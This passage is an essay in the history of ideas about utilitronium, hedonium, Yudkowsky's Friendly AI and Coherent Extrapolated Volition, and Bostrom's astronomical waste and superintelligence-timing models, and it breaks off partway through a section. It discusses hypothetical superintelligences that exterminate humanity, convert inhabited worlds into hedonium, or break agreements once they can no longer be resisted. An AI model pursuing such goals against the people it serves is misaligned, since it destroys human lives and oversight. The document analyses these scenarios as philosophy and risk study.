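In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky begins his explanation of goals with a thermostat, which turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, keeping the room near 73. A mind with goals pictures the world as it is and the world it wants, then chooses the action it predicts will lead from one to the other. Nothing in this procedure gives it a reason to want something else. Greater intelligence improves its predictions, but a moral argument can change its goals only if its design allows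 this.

So the makers have to supply a starting point. Bostrom agreed in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that it would be up to the designers to specify a superintelligence's original motivations. But Yudkowsky had told Bostrom in 1998 that people who write values into a machine will get them wrong. He still considered programmer error "nearly certain", so he spent most of the book on how an AI could recover from such errors.

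Yudkowsky divided the task of building Friendly AI into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (being able to learn what is friendly) and structure (wanting to learn it). He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, since anyone who builds a highly intelligent machine must already have solved the general problem of learning.

His example of a world divided over which side of the road to drive on can illustrate why structure matters. Suppose programmers tell an AI to save lives by making everyone drive on the left. If driving on the right turns out to be safer, an ordinary goal system can correct the mistake, because driving on the left was only a means of saving lives. But if the programmers got the ultimate goal wrong, more facts about traffic won't help, because the AI will judge every proposed correction by the goal it already has. The Alignment Forum's *Creating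 Friendly AI* entry makes this distinction and explains that a structurally friendly system was supposed to overcome errors in its ultimate goals and even in its makers' philosophy. To do this, it would have to treat the goals it was given as its makers' attempt to express something, and keep trying to work out what they meant.

Bostrom had proposed in 1999 that a superintelligence should interpret its values as its creators intended. Yudkowsky went further, writing that the AI would ideally do the friendly thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. His standard for whether they were wrong was the complicated mental machinery that humans use to judge such things.

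One of Yudkowsky's cases is close to utilitronium. Sceptics imagine an AI that is asked to prove a mathematical conjecture and exterminates humanity by turning the solar system into computing hardware. Yudkowsky replied that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, already knows that such an AI would be unfriendly. He argued that if an AI fully understood how people know this, it would not need a perfect definition of friendliness.

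Yudkowsky assumed "volition-based Friendliness", meaning that the AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. He suggested that death might be wrong only insofar as someone doesn't want to die. An AI following these principles couldn't turn an unwilling person into hedonium, however much pleasure that would produce, but it might convert a volunteer.

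### Coherent Extrapolated Volition, step by step

By May 2004 Yudkowsky had a proposal for what a Friendly AI should do. It should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they were better informed and wiser, as far as they would agree. The AI would start from everyone alive today, then about six billion people, and use models of their minds to estimate what they would want under four conditions:

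- If they knew more. Yudkowsky's character Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his volition is B.
- If they thought faster. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might find a much simpler one after another week of thought.
- If they were more the people they wished they were. Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people, but really because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so it isn't part of his volition.
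- If they had "grown up farther together". The AI has to model how people influence one another, since nobody's values develop in isolation.

These extrapolated wishes would often diverge. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only on strong agreement, which depended on how strong and clear people's wishes were as well as how many people shared them. If 60% of people had a weak and confused preference, 10% with a strong and clear one might be able to block it. He also wanted it to be easier to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the AI might have grounds to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill our lives with them. Where the answer depended on choices humanity had yet to make, the AI should keep the options open. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should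 call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky partly retracted these rules in the same paper. He decided that requiring so much agreement could make the AI's first program too hard to replace, so the rules might not belong in it. The first program only had to find out what program humanity would want to run, which might be completely different. The programmers could switch it off, and perhaps appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, but they were not allowed to adjust the result to their liking.

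Yudkowsky had several reasons for not writing a moral theory into the machine. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and a machine with only ten of them would override the rest, for example by keeping us safe at the cost of our liberty. The programmers' own moral views might also be wrong. Many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and Yudkowsky suspected that we too accept practices that later generations will regard as crimes.

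His other reason was fairness. He asked what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present beliefs and to consult everyone in the world, so he thought he should follow the same advice.

The proposal still allows for objective morality, though Yudkowsky thought a single unifying theory of what to care about "quite unlikely". If some moral argument would convince anyone who heard it with an open mind, it would convince the extrapolated humans, and the AI would act on it.

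### Utilitronium only if we would want it

Under this proposal, total utilitarianism is one of the opinions the AI would take into account. The AI would convert the reachable universe into utilitronium only if humanity, better informed, would want it to. The proposal's rules require wider agreement for narrower targets, and a universe of nothing but utilitronium is about as narrow as a target can be, so nearly everyone would have to want it. Without those rules, a large majority might be enough.

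Yudkowsky valued the "trillions or quadrillions or octillions" of people who might live in the future, but he believed those alive today "carry the seed complexity" from which the future's values would grow. He also wanted to protect love, fairness, mischief and much else besides happiness, and from 2007 he argued explicitly that happiness is not the only thing of value.

But he refused to guarantee anyone's survival. Christian Rovner, who sent him questions about the proposal, was uncomfortable that it contained no inalienable rights. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could learn about such rights only from people who believed in them, and that if he wrote down ten he would get at least three wrong. He conceded that if 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise everyone else, or even let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings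 and torture them.

For a total utilitarian this is a serious problem, because the minds that could contain most of the future's welfare would have no vote. Their welfare would count only as much as humans, on reflection, wanted it to. If humans turned out to care only about themselves, the AI might leave most of the possible welfare in the universe unrealised, and might permit a great deal of suffering. Humans would be much more likely to survive than under the plan of 1998, but only if Yudkowsky was right about what people would want.

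### Why should human wishes count?

Some readers asked Yudkowsky why anyone should care about extrapolated volitions at all. If the question is whether humans should survive when something better could replace them, using human wishes to decide seems to assume the answer.

Yudkowsky replied that any idea of what we should care about instead also comes from a human brain, and the AI has no other source for it. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he wrote. A utilitarian who programs a machine to maximise total welfare also starts from human values, namely her own. If she is wrong, her machine has no reason to correct her, whereas an AI that extrapolated everyone's wishes might discover the mistake.

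This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have a neutral alternative, including Yudkowsky in 1998, when he wanted to derive a goal without assuming any values. But it doesn't show that human wishes are the right place to start. If I judge that chimpanzees' suffering matters, the judgment comes from my brain, but it doesn't follow that their suffering matters only because humans wish it to. Someone who thinks their suffering matters could ask the programmers to extrapolate the wishes of chimpanzees as well.

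Yudkowsky preferred to let humanity decide later whether chimpanzees should have a say. He acknowledged that this "is still a decision". He claimed no moral authority for the outcome and called the proposal "just my attempt not to be a jerk". The proposal is a fair way to treat six billion people who might otherwise fight over the machine. A total utilitarian would object that it gives nothing to the far greater number of possible minds who can't fight for a share.

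## 2003: astronomical waste and the case for safety over speed

Stars that shine on lifeless planets give off energy that could have supported happy lives. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a seven-page paper in the journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom used the title phrase for the welfare we lose while the universe's resources go unused because we have not yet colonised it. He argued that total utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, even though the size of this loss may lead them to think that technology should advance as fast as possible.

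### How many lives per second

Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars. A civilisation might get 10⁴² computations per second from each star, using technology that engineers had sketched but not built. He estimated that simulating a human brain would take roughly 10¹⁷ computations per second or less, and thought that simulating realistic surroundings would add little. At those rates, each star could support about 10²⁵ simulated people. For readers who doubt that people could run on computers, he also assumed that an average star could sustain ten billion biological humans.

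| | Computer-run people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People in the supercluster | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The second and third rows match because the calculation treats a life as lasting about a century. Bostrom also cited the astronomer Milan Ćirković's estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which is based on the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom didn't rely on it because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost entropy to good use, and no known technology comes close to that.

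The first column requires that welfare not depend on biology, which is the second premise of the replacement argument. Both columns require that the lives be worth living. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, since most people think lives today are worth living. Neither column includes anything like hedonium. If engineers could build minds much happier than ours, a total utilitarian would have to raise the estimate of the loss.

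Even on the biological estimate, colonising space one second sooner would add more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom noted that few other good causes could compete with that, and that you don't have to be a utilitarian to agree. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty should also regret the waste, provided she doesn't give a person's good less weight because many others exist or because it lies in the future.

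### Ten million years for one percentage point

The argument so far favours hurrying, but humanity might also fail to colonise anything. Bostrom called a risk "existential" if it threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. He pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

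He didn't print the calculation, but it is short. Suppose the resources last T years and yield welfare at a steady rate, so that a delay of d years loses d/T of the total. If success is otherwise almost certain, one more percentage point of probability adds 1% of the total in expectation. The gain equals the loss when d = 0.01 × T, which is 10 million years if T is one billion. If the chance of success is only 50%, an extra point raises the expected total by 2%, which would justify a delay of nearly 20 million years.

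At 10³⁸ lives per century, a computer-run future lasting a billion years (10 million centuries) contains 10⁴⁵ lives. A year's delay means losing 10³⁶ of them, while a percentage point of risk means losing 10⁴³ in expectation, ten million times as many.

Bostrom therefore reduced the utilitarian's duty to maximise expected welfare to a simpler rule, "Minimize existential risk!" Speed still matters if it affects the risk. If humanity is likely to destroy itself while it waits, as Yudkowsky had feared in 1998, hurrying is safer. But a delay that makes success even slightly more likely is almost always worth it.

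### Tiny chances of enormous futures

The safety argument is more controversial when people use it to compare existential risk with other problems. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's claim, from a 2013 paper, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. That requires a future of only 10¹⁶ lives, since a one-in-100-million chance of saving them amounts to 100 million lives in expectation. With 10⁴⁵ lives at stake, a one-in-10³⁷ chance would be worth as much. Häggström, a mathematician, had written in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this sort of reasoning literally.

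His unease is reasonable. Nobody could distinguish an action that lowers the risk by one part in 10³⁷ from one that raises it by the same amount. Yet a total utilitarian who simply multiplies probability by value would have to let a million people die in order to take the first action. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for giving this much weight to tiny probabilities of vast gains.

The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the probabilities need not be tiny. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humans either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. This answers people who think a long future is too unlikely to bother with, but it helps a donor less, because a long future can be quite likely even though her donation has almost no chance of bringing it about.

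The objection is much weaker against Bostrom's comparison of safety with speed. If you divide the number of future lives by a trillion, the expected losses from delay and from risk shrink by the same factor, so reducing the risk by one percentage point still justifies a delay of 10 million years. The comparison depends on how long the future lasts, and a policy that lowers the risk by a whole percentage point doesn't rely on a tiny probability.

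### If every century is dangerous

Bostrom's calculation treats existential risk as something humanity faces once. If we survive it, we can use the galaxies for as long as they last. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers what happens if later centuries are dangerous too. In his simplest model, each century of human existence has value v and carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and of nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

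Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. Our chance of survival rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, because we keep this century and the expected value of all the later ones. The gain is the product of the two, which is f × v because r cancels. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain us only one century's worth of value. Someone who thinks the risk is high has more to prevent, but also expects a shorter future. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20%, but 0.5v when it is 2%.

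The same assumption shortens the delay that a utilitarian should accept. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% per year, so each year of delay reduces the expected value of the colonised future by that much. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, a relative gain of 1.25%, which makes up for between five and six years of delay rather than 10 million.

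One reply is that the future will be worth much more per century than the present. Thorstad calculates that cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, and 4.5v if it grows with the square. But Bostrom's figures imply a far steeper rise, since computers powered by the Sun alone could run 10²⁵ people. If we could build them within a few centuries, preventing extinction now would be enormously valuable even if civilisation lasted only a few centuries more. The rest of the supercluster would be out of reach, because it is about a hundred million light years across and a civilisation facing a 20% risk every century would almost certainly die out on the way.

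The other main reply is what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stays at 20%. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the figure drops to about 27v.

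Thorstad accepts that the hypothesis could rescue the case for making existential risk an overwhelming priority, but argues that it is poorly supported. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years depends on something like it. The hypothesis is easier to believe if you expect humanity to spread to many stars, so that no single disaster could kill everyone, or expect a benevolent superintelligence to keep the peace. Neither protects against every danger. For example, a hostile superintelligence could follow us to other stars.

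*Extinction risk and longtermism* also suggests that the risk may already be low. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought was at least ten times too high. In Thorstad's model, a lower risk makes each percentage point more valuable. But people who want to prioritize AI safety because they think AI has a good chance of killing everyone this century can't use this reply, so their case depends on the risk falling later.

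### Speed for the sake of people now alive

Bostrom gave a separate answer for utilitarians with a person-affecting view, who care about people alive now and not about adding more. If none of these people will live long enough to benefit from colonising space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive in 2003. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. Reducing existential risk would be very important to such a utilitarian, but it would have to compete with other causes.

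But some people now alive might live to enjoy the resources of other stars, if medicine could stop ageing in time. Given how often technological forecasts have been wrong, Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. He admitted that extra wealth does little for people who are already rich. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less. But future technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and billions of years of subjective life. If the benefits of these don't level off, even a 1% chance of them would be immensely valuable to people alive today.

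Such a utilitarian needs humanity to survive, but she also needs people alive today to live until the technology arrives, and they are dying of old age. This gives her a reason for speed that the total utilitarian lacks, and she must weigh it against the risk of catastrophe.

Twenty-three years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to work out how to weigh safety against speed. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumed, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x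 must be below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. Let p₀ be the risk if we launched today, and let r be the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is

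t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. In other words, we should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). After that, another year costs more in ordinary deaths than it saves by making the launch safer. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should go ahead once the risk is down to about 19%. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong includes these waits:

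| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

A total utilitarian with a billion-year future to protect would wait far longer. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and no other dangers, she should wait about 170 years, until the risk is around one in 100 million. But if other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, she should launch after about 38 years, when the risk is just under 1%. Binder (2021) studied this tradeoff for humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

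Bostrom's results for existing people also depend on his assumptions about value. In the case with a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If extra years also matter less to people who already have many, it then rises to 8.4. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the 3% discount alone changes the answer from launching immediately to never launching.

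Bostrom also expected safety work to go fastest once researchers had the actual system to study. He therefore favoured building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50% and early safety work is slow. The best plan is then to build the system at once, if that is possible, and wait 1.3 years before deploying it. Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait. Effective anti-ageing treatments would lengthen it. Bostrom warned that a badly run pause could drive research into secrecy or become a permanent ban, and said his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

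Many critics objected to what Bostrom had left out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He added that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a utilitarian planner decides whether to operate without considering the patient's wishes. Another commenter compared the framework to advising someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. The comparison is unfair because the model counts every living person's death equally, but the commenter was right that existing people also care about humanity's future.

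Bostrom answered that he didn't think this was the right moral view, all things considered. He was examining one part of a more complicated view, as his earlier papers had when they examined the consequences of counting all possible future people. He had planned to analyse the timing from that perspective too, but put it off to avoid making the paper longer.

Häggström thought this let Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion and then, when challenged, retreat to the claim that he was only doing a calculation. He also complained that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This seems right even if Bostrom's numbers are correct, because a surgeon also needs the patient's consent, however good the odds are.

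Other commenters thought the model left out a possible outcome worse than everyone's death, in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a future were as likely as the good one, lasted as long, and was as bad as the good one was good, the two would cancel out, and 40 ordinary years would be the better choice. Another reader asked why Bostrom hadn't estimated the chance that medicine would extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress there would justify a longer wait, but noted that it had been slow so far.

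### Earth-originating, not necessarily human

In Bostrom's 2003 paper, a person-affecting utilitarian wants today's people to survive because she cares about their welfare. A total utilitarian wants safety so that somebody will fill the galaxies with good lives. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes machines built on Earth. If happy machines replaced us and colonised the supercluster, the waste she wants to prevent would not occur.

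Her interest in AI safety therefore depends on what she expects to come after us. If an AI that kills everyone would probably also leave the universe without welfare, she and people who simply want humanity to survive will oppose the same projects. They disagree about an AI that would kill everyone and then create an enormous number of happy minds. To her, the main question about such an AI is whether it would really create them. (Bostrom's later work on moral uncertainty gives her another reason for caution.)

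A total utilitarian would also sacrifice the people alive today to avoid a very short delay. At 10²⁹ potential lives lost per second, eight billion people are equivalent to a delay of far less than a billionth of a second. In 1998 Bostrom wanted to postpone the Singularity by a year to improve everyone's chance of living through it. By the 2003 arithmetic, a total utilitarian could accept that delay only if it also made successful colonisation more likely. Otherwise she would give up 10³⁶ potential lives to save eight billion.

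Bostrom estimated that the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ computer-run people or 10²³ biological ones, a ratio of 10¹⁵. If humanity survived, colonised every star and permanently banned digital minds, it would realise about one part in a quadrillion of the potential he described. A total utilitarian who accepts the larger estimate would have to call that outcome an existential catastrophe.

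## 2007–2012: utilitronium is named and disputed

In 2003 Bostrom made his estimates in numbers of lives, and assumed that a total utilitarian would want to fill the galaxies with people whose lives are worth living. A hedonist has no special reason to do that, because the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure may not resemble a person. By 2010 people on LessWrong had names for matter arranged this way, and they disagreed about whether anyone should want it.

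### Where the words came from

The origin of "orgasmium" and "utilitronium" is unknown. In December 2001, Yudkowsky sent nine terms to transhumanists who were collecting definitions for a glossary. One was "computronium", and he joked that a true Extropian would consider it the natural state of matter. He didn't include "orgasmium" or "utilitronium", but the list was so short that their absence is only weak evidence that people weren't using them yet.

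"Utilitronium" was in use by 7 June 2010, when the contributor PeerInfinity created an entry for it on the LessWrong wiki (2010). PeerInfinity noted that the term was hard to find with a search engine but some commenters on the site had mentioned the concept, so the idea must be at least a little older.

The early edits already touch on the later dispute. PeerInfinity first wrote that a classical utilitarian's utilitronium would probably be computronium simulating minds in the greatest pleasure a mind can feel, then deleted the sentence two days later. A rewrite in July kept the example of a machine whose only goal is paperclips, for which utilitronium is paperclips, but added that for more complex values no uniform arrangement of matter is best. On that view, there is no utilitronium for someone who values friendship, discovery and variety, and the best world for her is a complicated one.

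The word "orgasmium" was in use by January 2011. LessWrong contributors had redirected it to the utilitronium entry, and one of them objected that orgasmium has to feel something, while utilitronium need not be sentient. The EA Forum credits "hedonium" to Carl Shulman's essay of 24 March 2012, which also introduced "dolorium" for its painful counterpart.

### Is happiness enough?

Yudkowsky rejected hedonism before LessWrong had an entry for any of these words. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalled the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much better that science couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to start taking them.

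Yudkowsky explained that he valued a real discovery together with someone's joy in it, and that neither was worth as much alone. To test whether he was only avoiding the unpleasant thought of living a lie, as a hedonist might suspect, he imagined entering a perfect simulation and taking a second pill to forget that it was one. He would still refuse, although he would never feel the loss. He also cared whether people reached a happy future by their own efforts or because someone had secretly steered them there.

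This is good evidence that Yudkowsky wanted more than happiness, but it doesn't prove he was right to. A hedonist can answer that evolution made us value truth because doing so helped our ancestors survive. In 1998 Yudkowsky had dismissed the wish to survive and have fun as "genetic puppet strings". By 2007 he no longer thought the origin of a value was a reason to discard it.

Members of LessWrong used orgasmium to argue both for and against the theory that happiness is the only thing we value. An AI programmed to maximise happiness might cover the universe with orgasmium. People who found that prospect terrible concluded that the theory was wrong. Others accepted the prospect and kept the theory. Some of them said that the idea of a continuing self is an illusion, so it doesn't matter whose pleasure it is, and nothing important is lost when a uniform mass of bliss replaces billions of separate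 people.

The hedonists also had to explain how to count pleasure. If an engineer slices a computer that is simulating a happy brain into two thinner machines that carry out the same steps side by side, is there now twice as much pleasure? One hedonist expected science to find the answer eventually. A critic asked what observation could settle it, and suggested a detector for "happiness radiation". Without an answer, a utilitarian can't tell which arrangement of matter is hedonium, because which one contains the most pleasure depends on the rule for counting.

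A later essay, *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, describes what might produce the most pleasure. One candidate is the moment when a man hears "yes" to his marriage proposal, run on a loop without the relationship that led up to it. Simulating people who know each other could be wasteful, because if each of 1,000 people has to keep a mental model of the other 999, the computer must maintain 999,000 models. It might produce more pleasure by running people who live alone, like Robinson Crusoe. The best arrangement might be endless copies of a butterfly enjoying a marigold.

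Some utilitarians would reply that pleasure probably requires consciousness and that consciousness requires something like a life. The essay argues that anyone who needs this to be true has already given up hedonism. If you would reject the butterflies even if they could feel bliss, you don't think pleasure is what fundamentally matters. That seems right, but the argument doesn't work against someone who would gladly accept the butterflies.

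### Pearce's shockwave

David Pearce, a transhumanist philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, argued that classical utilitarianism directly implies a duty to create utilitronium. By classical utilitarianism he meant the hedonistic kind, which counts both pleasure and pain. The blog Qualia Computing published an excerpt from his text in March 2019, but the original is probably several years older. He was already discussing the subject in Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013, which he collected in *Social Media Pre-2014* (2013).

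The classical utilitarians wrote for legislators, who could make people only somewhat happier by changing laws. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce asked what the same theory requires of someone who can redesign brains and matter. He answered that she should convert the world into whatever feels best. She should then send out von Neumann probes, which travel to other stars and copy themselves there, to do the same across the galaxy and then the local supercluster at close to the speed of light. The accelerating expansion of the universe would probably put matter beyond the supercluster out of reach.

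A utilitarian also couldn't dismiss the project because it is centuries or millennia away. She must value pleasure equally whenever it occurs, so if a shockwave is technically possible, she should already be working towards it. Pearce thought that for now this meant making intelligent beings happier, since a mind in constant, uniform bliss can't respond to good and bad news and so can't work on the project.

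Pearce knew that the idea appeals to almost no one. He suggested that people expect to lose themselves in the bliss, because it "wouldn't be me". But people also lose their sense of self during an orgasm, he argued, and nobody complains for that reason that it lasts too long. He asked whether anyone would want a far more intense pleasure to stop if it could last forever.

The answer may well be no, but that doesn't settle whether we should start. Someone addicted to a drug may not want to stop either, and we don't usually take that as proof that others should start. When Yudkowsky refused the pills, he had not tried them and expected that trying them would change his mind.

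Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which means he counts only the reduction of suffering. He thought classical utilitarianism might be more dangerous than his own view, although people often assume the reverse because the surest way to end all suffering would be to end all life. He argued that once intelligent beings have removed the biological causes of suffering, a negative utilitarian can leave a happy civilisation alone, whereas a classical utilitarian would still have to turn it into something happier. He also argued that negative utilitarians need humanity to survive, because only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals.

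The comparison is fair for a world that has abolished suffering and can be sure it won't return, but it is much weaker in ours. A negative utilitarian who could painlessly destroy all life today, animals included, would have no obvious reason to spend centuries on biotechnology instead while enormous suffering continued. So negative utilitarianism may be the greater threat until suffering is permanently abolished, after which classical utilitarianism may be.

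The number of people who would act on either theory also matters. According to Pearce, utilitronium can motivate only a rare sort of person who loves simple systems. But one such person might be enough to bring it about if she programs a superintelligence. In LessWrong comments collected on his website, HedWeb, as *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce wrote that if he expected an AI to improve itself explosively, and didn't want to become utilitronium, he might regard classical utilitarian AI researchers as a severe existential risk. He was sceptical that such an explosion would happen. On HedWeb in 2025, he was still contrasting his view with one that obliges a superintelligence to obliterate a blissful civilisation.

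### Converting only the empty stars

Pearce also proposed a compromise that he called theoretically inelegant. The shockwave would start outside the inhabited region and spread away from it. Inside, people would live with "gradients of bliss". They would still have better and worse moments, but even the worst would be better than anything we can feel now. He thought most people who object to becoming utilitronium probably wouldn't mind turning lifeless matter into it, such as a rock on the far side of the moon.

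On LessWrong he presented this as a possible agreement between three kinds of utilitarian. Negative utilitarians could accept any outcome that creates no new suffering. Most preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy people's preferences, would be indifferent to a sea of hedonium around the inhabited stars. Classical utilitarians would get nearly everything they want. (He added that nobody with a sense of the absurd should propose a pan-galactic policy in a blog post.)

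Bostrom estimates that the supercluster has about 10 trillion stars, so a classical utilitarian who spares the solar system gives up one part in 10 trillion. She should accept that loss if it raises her chance of getting the rest by more than the same fraction, for instance because people who expect to survive are less likely to fight her. But this only gives her a reason to make the deal. Once the probes have won and nobody can resist, by her own theory she should break it and take the solar system too. People living there would want a guarantee that doesn't depend on her continuing to find them useful.

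Pearce was probably too quick to assume that everyone else would be indifferent. People might not miss a moon rock, but some hope their descendants will settle other galaxies, and they would lose that chance. Bostrom suggested a similar division in 2014.

### Selling an unpopular future

Users of Felicifia, an internet forum for utilitarians, discussed what to do about utilitronium in practice. Tomasik's *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, a discussion from about 2013, starts from the premise that humanity's survival does little for pleasure unless the survivors choose to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then spend 0.1% of its resources on hedonium. Raising the chance to 81% increases the expected amount of hedonium by 1.25%, while persuading people to spend 0.2% doubles it.

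Brian Tomasik admitted that utilitronium is "not widely seen as good". A member called Arepo thought it might be better to encourage happiness-causing behaviour that spreads by itself, and wondered whether the first person to hold a door open for someone had produced more happiness than anyone else in history. Tomasik agreed that the best way to change values could be indirect. But he couldn't think of an indirect way to promote utilitronium that would achieve more per dollar than direct advocacy, because being polite would lead few people to support it.

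Another member, Hedonic Treader, advised using the word only with rationalists who already knew it. He would rather describe simulated people doing things they love, without suffering, on hardware as small and cheap as a USB stick. He conceded that this wasn't hedonium, only the closest thing to it that ordinary people might find appealing, and that most of them rejected it anyway.

Nobody in the discussion had data on whether any of these approaches worked. The milder description also has a drawback, since the supporters it wins over may want happy people and object as strongly as anyone to replacing them with something more efficient. Tomasik had less at stake than the others because he mainly wanted to prevent terrible experiences. He was explaining what someone who cared a lot about pleasure should do, not promoting utilitronium himself.

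### Would pain cancel out the pleasure?

Anyone hoping for a future full of hedonium has to consider that some of it might be dolorium. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman expressed the value of a colonised galaxy to a hedonist as the energy spent on hedonium multiplied by H (the pleasure it yields per joule), minus the energy spent on dolorium multiplied by D (the pain it yields per joule).

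He expected H and D to be equal because whatever pain requires of a mind, such as memory or a connection to its decisions, pleasure seems to require as well. He thought even weak benevolence might then be enough to make the future good. Suppose colonists use 2% of the galaxy's energy for hedonium and 1% for dolorium, and each percent yields 100 units of pleasure or pain. The net result is 100 units of pleasure. If the same energy produced three times as much pain, there would be 200 units of pleasure and 300 of pain, and the galaxy would be worse than an empty one.

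One reader told Shulman that he would care more about the pain even if H and D were equal. Shulman answered that this is a moral judgment about how to weigh pain against pleasure, and doesn't change how much energy each requires. He also suspected that people give pain more weight partly because nobody has yet felt pleasure as intense as hedonium's. Knutsson (2017) accepted that engineers could create beings with far stronger pleasures and pains than ours, but disputed Shulman's treatment of energy and symmetry. Equal energy requirements are a reasonable first guess, but they are open to doubt because nobody has built the hardware, and making it would take further resources that the guess doesn't cover.

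Hedonic Treader, who also commented on Shulman's essay, expected there to be little of either substance. He argued that if colonists compete for resources, those who spend them on bliss will lose to those who spend them on reproducing. He also thought hedonium would lead to dolorium, since rivals could extort resources from a civilisation of hedonists by threatening to create enormous amounts of pain. Another reader asked whether promises of extreme pleasure would be just as common as threats.

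### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In another 2012 essay, Shulman argued that colonists who care about welfare needn't lose the race to colonise space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start spreading through an otherwise empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

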